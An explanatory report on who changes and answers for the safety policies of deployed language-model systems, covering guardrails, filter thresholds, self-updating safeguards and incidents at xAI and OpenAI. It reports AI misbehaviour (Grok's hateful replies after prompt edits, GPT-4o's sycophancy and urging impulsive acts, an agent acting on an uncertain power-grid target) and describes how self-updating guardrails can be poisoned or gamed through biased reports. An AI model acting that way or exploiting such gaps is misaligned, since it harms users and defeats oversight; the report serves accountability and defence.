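# Accountability for AI Safety Policies Rewritten at Deployment

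## Where a deployed model's safety policy is kept, and who can change it

Chatbots and other AI systems built on large language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text, decline some requests, answer others with a warning and pass a few to a person. A system's safety policy is the set of rules that limit what it will do, and a safeguard is any component that enforces the policy. Developers train part of the policy into the model before release. The rest is kept outside the model, in written instructions, filters and settings that people, and sometimes programs, can change while the system is in use.

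Such changes are routine. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies relevant to accountability for language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note that developers update models, safety layers and instructions after release, while the companies using the models alter the documents and prompts around them. The system a regulator inspects may be different a week later. Outsiders mostly judge an AI system by reports, tests and approvals that predate these changes, so it matters where the policy is kept and who can change it.

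### One request, from complaint to refund

A hypothetical customer of a ride-hailing company tells its support assistant that the driver never came and asks for a refund. The first steps of the message's route are those that *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes for assistants at Uber.

A message first goes through a guardrail, a separate model or set of rules that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Uber's guardrail is a mid-sized language model that reads the message along with lists of what the assistant should and should not handle, then outputs a single token meaning allow or block. Each assistant's lists are rules stored in a database as numbered versions, and a central list of known attacks applies to all assistants.

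Editing the lists changes what gets through, even without retraining the guardrail model. On Pal and colleagues' benchmark, the model caught 83.3% of the requests that fell outside an assistant's job when it used a list of permitted topics, and 93.5% after one round of rewording. Adding a list of forbidden topics raised the figure to 96.8%, but also raised the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

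Retraining the guardrail takes longer. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), by Ming, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies, puts the manual cycle at between a few days and a couple of weeks for each new threat, and an automated one at 16 to 24 hours.

If the guardrail lets the complaint through, the main model receives it preceded by a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) writes the response as $r = f_\theta(s, u)$, where $u$ is the user's message, $s$ is the system prompt and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. $\theta$ does not change while the model is answering requests, but anyone who can edit $s$ can still change $r$.

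Some safety rules are in the system prompt, $s$. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it made the child safety section of the Claude app's system prompt much longer and added guidance on disordered eating, according to a summary on daily.dev. Only some of these edits are public. Anthropic's *System prompts* pages show one version of the core prompt for each current model, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and none of the updates apply to customers who build on the model through its programming interface (API).

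A deployed model's weights hold whatever safety policy the developer trained into them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public rulebook for model behaviour, which separates hard rules that neither business customers nor users can override from defaults that they can. The rulebook covers the model but not other parts of the product, such as memory, monitoring and enforcement. The written rules and the trained ones may differ for a time, because OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead and acknowledges that training can lag behind an update.

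To issue a refund, the assistant has to call a payment tool, and tool permissions determine which actions it may take on its own. The guardrails that Pal and colleagues evaluated would help little here, because they screen the user's message and the final reply but not the actions in between. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a model that checks those actions and sorts each proposed one into execute, ask a person, or refuse. A single number, the decision threshold, sets how readily it executes instead of asking. By changing it, an operator can use the same trained model to require confirmation of nearly every change to a health record and to let routine edits to a private notepad go ahead.

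An action sorted into "ask" goes to a human reviewer, and the policy in force then depends on who that reviewer is and what they may overrule. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often refers to human oversight without specifying who reviews the action, on what evidence, or with what authority.

The drafted reply then goes back through the guardrail and, in many products, through a content filter that scores text for harm and blocks anything above a set level. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, part of the manual for its AI platform, describes a default that blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or higher. Any customer may change the level but needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off.

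The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines two roles that help identify who changes a safety policy. Under *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A ride-hailing company that builds an assistant on another firm's model and runs it under its own brand seems to fit both definitions.

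| Where the policy is | Who can normally change it | How fast | What record the change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Model developer | Slowest: needs new training and a release | A new model version |
| System prompt | Developer in its own apps; deployer in products built on the model | From the next conversation | Partly public for Anthropic's apps; elsewhere, whatever the author keeps |
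| Guardrail model | Guardrail vendor or the deployer's engineers; in some designs an automatic process | Days to weeks by hand at Sangfor, under a day when automated | A new guardrail version |
| Decision threshold | Deployer, within the vendor's limits | At once, even for a single request | Saved settings, plus the details of each call if someone logs them |
| Stored rules and memory | Deployer's staff; the user, for personal instructions; in some designs an automatic process | At once in principle; Uber adds tests, review and a trial run | A policy version logged with every interaction at Uber; varies elsewhere |
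| Tool permissions | Deployer | As fast as a settings change | Depends on the deployer's logs |
| Human review | Deployer, which assigns reviewers and their authority | As fast as staff can take new instructions | Review notes and sign-offs |

### Three kinds of change

The most familiar kind of change is an edit by a person, and Uber has a strict procedure for it. Staff must edit a copy of the live list, then test the copy on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. The test excludes the examples that prompted the change. An independent reviewer must approve every activation. The new list then runs in "shadow mode", labelling live messages without blocking any, before a limited rollout, and the old list is kept ready in case of problems. Software can suggest wording, but Pal and colleagues report that it cannot approve its own suggestions or change the live policy. Anyone who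 later asks why the assistant refused a customer can start from the list's version number and its review.

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* reports that practitioners in many product organisations tune the system prompt and filter by hand. It proposes using a program instead, which searches a fixed set of settings for the best balance between successful attacks, harmful output on innocent requests, and delay. A person still chooses which settings to include and decides how they are scored, but the program picks the setting.

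In the second kind of change, a customer supplies its own policy with each request, so one model can run under thousands of policies on the same day. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the open-source safety group ROOST, describes a downloadable classifier built to take the customer's written policy along with the text to check. A revised policy takes effect immediately, without retraining. Mainstream services allow similar changes to filter thresholds. On Microsoft's platform, a request can name a filter configuration that overrides the deployment's own for that call, so reconstructing a decision later requires the call as well as the saved settings. Google's *Safety settings* page describes thresholds that developers can set for each request to a Gemini model. These adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later because Google considers the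 model safe enough without them, but developers cannot turn off protections against core harms such as child endangerment.

It is less certain that the model follows the policy it receives. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched its label in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply customers' policies, switched in only 36%. Shuffling the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 points. When a customer deletes a rule, the model may therefore keep applying it, and someone has to test the model to find out.

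The remaining kind is the self-updating safeguard, which changes its own rules, memory or weights based on what it encounters in use, with little or no human work per change. Some designs store past attacks and look them up when a new message arrives; others, like Sangfor's, retrain the guardrail. People at Sangfor have approved the process. They also confirm that a threat is real and take over when the automatic loop fails, but they do not write the individual changes.

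### What accountability means

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can ask it for information about its actions, discuss the answer, and impose a sanction. Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215. Clause 61 had the barons elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of them could take a grievance to the king and claim redress, and force could follow if he gave none. For AI, a responsible person or company must explain a decision, correct it, and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The forum may be a manager, a court, a regulator or the public. In this account, sanctions matter mainly because they lead to better systems.

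Accountability is easily confused with causation, technical attribution and legal liability. Suppose an employee of the ride-hailing company loosens a filter threshold on Monday, and on Wednesday the assistant gives a customer dangerous advice about a medicine. Causation concerns whether the old threshold would have stopped the advice. Technical attribution concerns which component, in which version, let it through, and good logs can be enough to determine this. Legal liability concerns whether a court would make somebody pay, and whom. The company was already accountable on Tuesday, when nobody had been hurt. It owed an explanation for the looser threshold, and a correction if the reasons were poor.

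*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as part of accountability, but Chaturvedi and colleagues separate the two and call liability without accountability "punishment without proof". Separating them works better for changes to safeguards, because most changes harm no one and never reach a court, yet somebody should still be able to explain why they happened.

An explanation depends on records scattered among several parties, none of whom sees the whole system. In Chaturvedi and colleagues' scheme, the maker of the base model accounts for its part through published documents and evaluation reports, the application's developer through logs and design notes, the deploying organisation through its policies and audit trails, and the professional who relied on the output through a sign-off.

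### Model cards, tests and conformity assessments

A model card is a developer's published account of a model, including test results and known limits. A system card covers the model together with its safeguards. These cards let buyers, researchers and officials judge what the model is fit for without repeating the developer's work. Each card describes the version the developer had when writing it.

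Testing a system before release means running a chosen set of inputs through it and counting the failures, so that the developer can decide whether to release it and on what terms. The EU AI Act likewise defines "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation that confirms expected performance before the system goes on the market or into service. The results apply only to the prompt, thresholds and rules in place during the test, so Microsoft advises customers to repeat their measurements after adding a filter.

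A conformity assessment shows whether a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Depending on the system, the provider or an outside body carries it out. A change that the provider foresaw and planned for in the assessment is not a "substantial modification", a term on which the Act's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines. Apart from such planned changes, the assessment covers only the system as it was when assessed, even though the Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

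When a customer asks for a refund, the system prompt may be newer than the model card, and the threshold may be looser than the one tested. Who must notice, test, report and pay when the model card and test results no longer describe the system?

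## How a safeguard updates itself after release

Self-updating safeguards differ mainly in whether they rewrite the guardrail's weights, a memory it consults, or a set of written rules. Guardrails that read each customer's own policy rewrite nothing. What a safeguard rewrites largely determines whether anyone can later read a change, undo it, or identify the person who decided on it.

### Retraining the guardrail at Sangfor

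Sangfor put v0, the first version of its current guardrail, into production on 30 March 2026. The guardrail is a small model with 1.7 billion weights that judges each conversation harmful or harmless, assigns a category of harm and gives a short justification. Since April, most updates have come from Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), a set of programs that runs behind the guardrail and retrains it. Ming and colleagues follow six rounds of retraining, from v0 to v6.

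A round begins with a threat that the guardrail handles badly. The threat may be a new jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. Sangfor's blue team, the staff who defend its products, collects new jailbreaks by hand from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, preprints and security forums. The threat may also be a harmful topic missing from the guardrail's training. Customers report most of these, as when a bank notices that requests for help with gambling are getting through, but SESG also searches live traffic for them.

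The search relies on a novelty score. A separate model turns each conversation $x$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, that represents its meaning. SESG then finds the $k = 10$ most similar conversations in the training data and averages their distance from $x$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in \mathrm{NN}_k(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr)$$

A high score means the training data contained little like the conversation. SESG keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores and groups similar ones into clusters. A cluster goes to the blue team only when it has at least 30 conversations, so a few odd messages cannot start a round. The team decides whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless shift in what customers talk about, or noise.

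If the threat is real, the team writes a description of it, attaches at least 30 examples and states where the boundary lies. A person sets policy in this step, which takes about two hours. For gambling, the boundary is whether a text advances gambling. Advice on how to bet counts as harmful, but an analysis for a regulator does not, even if the two use mostly the same words.

The remaining steps are automated. Three large language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. When the threat is a new topic, the harmless examples cover that topic too, so that the guardrail cannot succeed by blocking the whole topic. A program compares each label with the blue team's boundary, checks the mix of examples, and sends faulty examples back for repair.

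SESG then adjusts the batch to the deployed guardrail's mistakes. The guardrail labels every example eight times. SESG keeps each example that the guardrail got wrong even once, or on which its average confidence was 0.8 or lower. It keeps only a sample of the easy examples, and takes more of them from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the guardrail already handles well. It does this because errors on an unfamiliar threat tend to be mostly of one kind, either missed harmful messages or blocked harmless ones. On gambling, v0 caught only 42.6% of harmful messages. On role-play framing, a type of jailbreak, it caught nearly all harmful messages but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones.

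Ming and colleagues measure the result in F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that the guardrail catches. Training on the hard examples alone lowered the score by 8 to 9 points on both threats. Training on the full batch worked about as well as training on the adjusted one, so the main benefit of the adjustment is a smaller training set.

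Each round trains a fresh copy of the base model on everything kept so far, and a routing program decides what to do with the result:

- It deploys the new version if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.
- It orders a new batch of examples if F1 on the new threat is below 90.
- In between, it adds a corrective stage of training that penalises missed threats more heavily than false alarms.
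- After two failures, it hands the threat to a person.

The corrective stage lengthens a round from 16 hours to 24. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, which the models that write the examples handle poorly.

SESG improved on all six threats in the detailed study between v0 and v6. The largest gain was on territorial-sovereignty misinformation, where F1 rose from 21.6 to 99.1, and the smallest was on role-play framing, where it rose from 84.1 to 97.9. v6 scored at least 96 on each of the other four: classical-Chinese rewriting, mathematical-symbolic obfuscation, physical-harm misinformation and gambling facilitation. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of published attacks that SESG had never trained on. On six public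 tests of general screening, v6 did better than v0 on five and 0.2 points worse on the sixth.

Sangfor's ten categories of harm follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where the product runs, and they include subversion of state power and damage to the nation's reputation. The same system would enforce a different list just as efficiently. The people who wrote those rules are therefore partly responsible for what v6 blocks, as are the customers and blue-team staff who added to them.

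It is less clear who approves a finished version. Ming and colleagues mention that updates must pass a release review, but they do not count it among the points at which people act.

### Learning from user reports

Retraining a guardrail requires specialised hardware and thousands of examples. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud AI Research and Seoul National University, leaves the guardrail's weights alone and changes the notes it reads. Users report decisions as wrong, and at the end of each day a larger model turns the new reports into at most three general rules. One such rule allows people in confidential jobs to share information that is already public.

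The next day, LiSA looks up the rules closest in meaning to each request and adds them to the guardrail's prompt. If it finds no relevant rules, the guardrail decides as it did before.

A rule drawn from a single complaint may well be wrong, so LiSA has a confidence gate. For each general rule, it counts the reports that support the rule ($s$) and those that contradict it ($c$). It initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so after the reports the rule's true accuracy has the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\, 1+c)$. LiSA uses the rule only if the 5th percentile of this distribution is at least 0.55, which means there is at least a 95% probability that the rule's true accuracy is 0.55 or higher.

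When nothing contradicts a rule, the 5th percentile is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$. That is 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so a rule needs five supporting reports. With one contradiction, it needs about seven. A plain accuracy score would make a rule with one success out of one look perfect.

General rules can still be too coarse. For example, colleagues may share routine information but should not pass on a client's insurance details to someone who doesn't need them. When similar cases have received opposite labels, LiSA writes narrower local rules for each label. These rules bypass the gate, and the guardrail receives them with their counts.

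Kim and colleagues tested this in simulated deployments of five or ten days, using three sets of cases about privacy and harmful actions. The unchanged guardrail had an average F1 of 0.818 (1 is perfect), and LiSA raised it to 0.962. When the researchers flipped some of the reported labels at random, F1 was 0.933 with 10% of labels wrong and 0.917 with 20% wrong. Without the gate, the score at 20% fell to 0.854, so the gate accounts for most of the resistance to bad reports.

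No person approves the rules in LiSA. Users supply the reports, and the operator sets the threshold. The operator can make it stricter for rules that allow things than for rules that refuse them, but Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this controls the balance of errors.

### Rewriting the written rules

Other systems edit the rules directly. In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) at the company Distyl AI built a guardrail that consists of plain-language instructions to a language model. To start, a program drafted 23 rules from 100 labelled conversations and merged them into six. On 652 new conversations, the six rules reached an F1 of 91%. About one in ten of the conversations they flagged was harmless.

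After release, Lattice updates its rules without human involvement. It runs each conversation through both its specific rules and a general-purpose safety check. If the general check flags a conversation that none of the rules flag, Lattice treats it as a gap in the rules. A language model then writes variants of the conversation, as an attacker would, to find which ones get past the rules. Lattice broadens rules that missed something, narrows rules that raised false alarms, writes new ones and merges near-duplicates. It keeps the new set only if F1 has not fallen, and otherwise restores the old one.

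In the one run that Broadhurst and colleagues report, Lattice found eight gaps in 100 conversations about ethics, generated 24 test cases and made five edits. F1 rose from 86% to 93%, but both scores come from those same 100 conversations, so they are weak evidence about new conversations. Calculating F1 also requires correct labels, which live conversations don't have. A company using Lattice would have to get labels from someone, and that person's judgement would then influence the rules.

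*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases or payment services. The model that does the tasks never changes, but the system also includes five kinds of text file. After every task, a second language model reviews what happened and may edit these files.

| File | What it holds | When the program may change it |
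|---|---|---|
| Memory | Short lessons from past tasks | After a single task, if feedback confirms a failure |
| Permission | Limits on what the agent may do without authorisation | After a single task, if feedback supports a general lesson |
| Skills | Step-by-step procedures | Edits to existing skills come first; a new skill needs the same failure in at least three tasks |
| Prompt | General instructions to the agent | Sparingly, for problems that affect many tasks |
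| Guard policy | How the agent should interpret the guardrail's verdicts | Rarely, and only after repeated misreadings |

The program's instructions rank "no change" above all five other options and forbid it to change the tools, the running code, the task model or the evaluator that grades the results. The guardrail's weights are updated on a separate, slower schedule. In the main experiment, they changed once, after 512 tasks.

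In one example, set in a simulated power grid, a user asked the agent to deal with outages in the northern part of a city. The agent noted that it could not tell which grid was the northern one, then sent a repair crew to its best guess and tried to restore power there. From this one failure, the program wrote a lasting instruction to stop changing critical infrastructure once such a doubt arises and instead ask the user, check further or offer a plan.

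Of the 1,024 tasks, 14.0% ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 28.4% for the same system without updates and 24.1% for the best rival that also updated itself. The agent also completed 76% of tasks, compared with 44% without updates. These results depend on feedback from the benchmark's own grader, which indicated to the program after each task whether the outcome had been unsafe. A company running a real agent has no such grader and would have to rely on complaints, spot checks or another model's assessment.

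### A different policy for each customer

Guardrails that take the policy as input can adapt to a new one without retraining. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, describes a guardrail trained on 40,000 different policies. Some of the rules have little to do with safety in the usual sense, such as those forbidding discounts or returns on orders more than 60 days old. Others permit what an ordinary guardrail might block, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

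On a test built from policies that were not in the training data, the largest DynaGuard model had an F1 score of 73.1%. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guardrail for a fixed list of harms, scored 13.1%, even though the researchers gave it the policy as a custom category. DynaGuard can explain which rule a reply broke. When Hoover and colleagues passed these explanations to a chat model and let it try again, the share of instructions it followed rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

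Li and colleagues' Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) gives verdicts such as "unsafe, policy 4", so an auditor has a specific clause to start from. To save time, LPG reasons in ten internal steps made up of numbers instead of words. It takes about three-quarters of a second per message, roughly one-eleventh of the time a model of similar size needs when it reasons in text.

LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy across two tests, but most of its lead came from one of them. In the other, the researchers shuffled the rules and sometimes deleted the relevant one, and LPG scored 72.2% compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard's largest model. The clause number is therefore a useful record of LPG's output, but it does not prove that the clause produced the verdict, and nobody can read the ten steps in between to check.

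With either model, each company's own staff write its policy, so it is usually easy to find out who wrote a change, as long as someone has kept the text sent with each request.

### What someone can read, undo and attribute

| Design | What changes | Who decides on each change | What someone can read later | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESG | The guardrail's weights | Blue team confirms the threat; programs do the rest | Threat description, training examples, version number | Return to the previous version |
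| LiSA | Rules in memory | Nobody; user reports set it off | Rules, their counts and the reports behind them | Delete the rule and what produced it |
| Lattice | Written rules | Nobody | The rules | Restore the earlier set |
| SafeCoEvo | Five kinds of text file, and the guardrail's weights | Nobody; a language model writes the edits | The files and a record of each edit | Reverse the edit, or return to earlier weights |
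| DynaGuard and LPG | Only the policy sent with the request | The customer's staff | The policy; for LPG, also the clause it cites | Send the old policy again |

SESG has the clearest link to a human decision. Someone on Sangfor's blue team agreed that gambling requests were a threat and wrote a description of which ones to block. The change is the hardest to read, because it consists of new values for 1.7 billion parameters. The description explains why v4 exists, but only testing can reveal everything that v4 does differently. Undoing a round is simple because each version starts again from the base model, so changes in a discarded version don't carry over to the next.

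Rule-writing systems show what changed, but it is hard to find anyone who decided on the change. One of Lattice's rules covers bringing weapons to school, underage vaping, misleading clients and unauthorised activities in prisons. Any manager could read the rule, but it is hard to explain why it includes prisons, because a program produced it through repeated rewriting and merging. Broadhurst and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem in regulated fields that require audit trails, and leave versions that include a human decision-maker to future work.

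SafeCoEvo keeps better records, which would help an investigator. Every edit has an identifier, a description of the failure, the evidence, a supposed root cause, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might harm. But the model that proposes the edit also writes the justification, and the automatic check before an edit takes effect covers only the structure of the files. It does not rerun any tasks to test whether the edit helps.

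Changes in LiSA are awkward to undo because the system rebuilds its memory at every refresh from the rules it has drafted and the reports it has received. If an operator deletes a bad rule but leaves that material in place, the rule may return the next day.

People choose the settings that govern a safeguard's changes, even when nobody approves each change. Sangfor decided to penalize missed threats more heavily than false alarms in the corrective stage. LiSA's operator chooses the 0.55 setting, and Lattice's operator can weight wrong flags against missed harms. These settings determine how many legitimate requests the company is willing to block to stop a harmful one. The company can identify who chose them and should be able to defend the choice, even though it may not be able to say who wrote a particular rule.

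### What updating gains, and how it goes wrong

The argument for updating guardrails is that frozen ones fall behind. Before SESG, Sangfor's staff could handle at most three or four new threats a month. On the six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail, none of eight static guardrails matched v6, although some were five times its size. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the threats, since all six had given v0 trouble. A guardrail from another country that ignores false claims about territory may also have a different policy rather than an outdated one.

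Sangfor's practical alternative to automation was to update by hand, which usually gave similar or slightly lower scores. By that comparison, automation saves one to three days per threat and a good deal of staff time. Whether this justifies giving up human review of each change depends on how much damage a new attack can do in three days. A fast-spreading jailbreak may do a lot, while a support assistant that is slightly too generous with refunds probably won't do much.

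An automatic update also helps only if something triggers it. Ming and colleagues compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, another self-updating guardrail, which retrains when it detects messages that look unusual. Misinformation about territory looks like ordinary text, so it never triggered retraining, and AdaptiveGuard's F1 on that threat stayed at 18.8. Similarly, Lattice cannot detect a gap that its general-purpose check also misses.

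Bad reports are a more serious worry, because anyone who can influence what a safeguard learns from can influence the safeguard. Sangfor keeps its human confirmation step partly for this reason, and accepts the delay. LiSA relies on its gate, but the test of that gate was fairly easy. Kim and colleagues flipped labels independently and at random, and they acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or wrong in a consistent direction. Their simulation also returned every mistake as a report. Customers of a ride-hailing company would complain when the assistant wrongly refused them a refund, but few would report a refund they did not deserve, so the rules would gradually become more generous even if every report was honest.

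The gate is also easier to pass than a five-report threshold might seem, because in the experiments a new general rule starts with credit for every report that day whose label agrees with it, whatever the report was about. Five complaints about five different refusals would be enough to activate a new permissive rule immediately, if no report that day had the opposite label. Local rules have no threshold, and two similar cases with opposite labels are enough to create them.

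Even accurate information can cause over-blocking. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a genuine, correctly identified attack can lead a self-updating defence to adopt too broad a rule, which still stops the attack but also blocks legitimate actions. A company that tested only whether the defence still blocked attacks would miss this. SafeCoEvo's guardrail shifted slightly towards over-blocking without any attacker. After its update, it recognised more unsafe cases on two outside tests, but the share of safe cases it correctly passed fell from 86.4% to 86.0% on one and from 89.6% to 88.4% on the other.

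Updates can also reduce over-blocking. Retraining Sangfor's guardrail to handle role-play framing cut the share of harmless messages it blocked from 66.9% to 1.7%. The retraining could correct this because SESG generates harmless examples for every threat, whereas a system that learns only from attacks has none to learn from.

The remaining danger is that a safeguard loses protections it used to have. Cheng and colleagues tested SafeCoEvo on tasks it had not learned from. On 200 tasks involving deliberate attacks, the updated system had no unsafe outcomes, while the version without updates was unsafe in 20% of cases. But on 100 tasks that tested ordinary safety, the updated system was unsafe in 23% of cases and the version without updates in 17%. This difference is small, and it disappeared when the guardrail learned from twice as many tasks. However, the combined score showed a large improvement,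 so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the decline.

Pruning carries a similar risk. When Lattice first builds its rules, it deletes any that never apply in its simulated conversations, to keep the set short. A rule against something rare and very dangerous might never apply in a sample of 100 conversations, so it could be deleted along with the pointless ones.

Sangfor guards against such losses by retraining on all its past examples, and so far this has worked. F1 on classical-Chinese rewriting was 96.7 when the guardrail was first trained on it and 96.2 five versions later. But general screening sometimes got worse. When v4 added gambling, the score on one public test fell by four points, and the deployment rule did not cover that test. The rule also compares each version only with the one just before it. If five updates in a row each lowered the score on an old protection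 by four points, all five would pass, and the guardrail would be 20 points worse on that protection even though no one had decided to accept that loss.

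## How AI companies change the safeguards of released models

Sangfor lets programs retrain its guardrail, but staff at the best-known chatbot companies decided on most of the changes those companies have documented. The companies wrote the fullest accounts in 2025 to explain mistakes.

### Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its chatbot Grok partly as an account on the social network X, where it replies to people's posts. In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported, and said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because anyone could read the prompt. Openness did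 help, but only once the instruction was already live.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone again changed the prompt for Grok's X account. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Within two days, xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. xAI then restored the previous prompt, according to The Decoder.

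xAI promised three controls:

- It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change.
- It would add checks so that no employee could alter the prompt without review.
- It would have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the exact wording. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that the company never explained how an unauthorised person got such access, or why nobody noticed at first. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the new checks would fix the problem.

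Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds Grok's X account brought back a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI switched off the account's replies. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

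xAI found the cause by experiment, including ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the lines that the company blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. None of the three reads like a safety rule, so a company that reviewed only the safety section of its prompt would have let them through.

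xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt. In the passages that Engadget quotes, it names nobody who approved the update and no test that the update had passed.

The May controls did not prevent the July failure because they covered employees who edit the prompt directly, and the July instructions arrived through a code update. xAI also published its prompts, but it copied them to GitHub by hand, so the public version could differ from the one in use. The software developer Simon Willison looked for the "politically correct" line in the history of the published prompts and could not find it. He recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it deploys one.

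### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known reversal involved the model's weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened in much more detail than xAI gave.

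To update a model, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and trains it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

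The update went through a substantial review. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users liked it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results. It chose to launch, and later said this was "the wrong call" but did not identify who made it.

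The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault, because flattery earns a thumbs-up in training and also makes people prefer the new version in a trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI mentions no separate test of the Sunday night edit. Skipping one may be reasonable in an emergency, but the quickest remedy was the same type of change that had caused trouble at xAI.

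OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it gave little detail in its release notes. It promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, sometimes invite users to try a version early, and announce even small model updates along with their known limitations.

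There are signs that OpenAI has kept its promise to announce changes to the models in ChatGPT. When it updated two smaller models in October 2026, it published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on jailbreaks, mental health, users under 18 and deception. But OpenAI did not mention filters or system prompts in its promise, so the promise does not clearly cover an edit like the one on that Sunday night.

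### Filters that start strict

OpenAI also routinely changes the filters around its models. An ordinary safety classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a written policy, rather than on the policy itself, so a new policy requires new labels and more training. According to Pal and colleagues, Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers from a policy in plain language, so an edit to the policy has no effect until Anthropic retrains them.

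OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that reads the safety policy each time it makes a decision. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and devotes a lot of computing power to checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

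For subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out the relevant messages, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. OpenAI can therefore change what gets through by editing the policy or by making the first classifier more or less sensitive. Sometimes the check runs in the background so the user does not have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if the check finds something unsafe.

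Starting with strict safeguards is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it also means that OpenAI expects to loosen some of them after launch, while the model keeps the same name and weights. The company does not explain who approves each adjustment, which tests it has to pass, or whether anyone outside the company learns of it. Because the policy is text, the old version should be easy to restore if someone has kept a copy.

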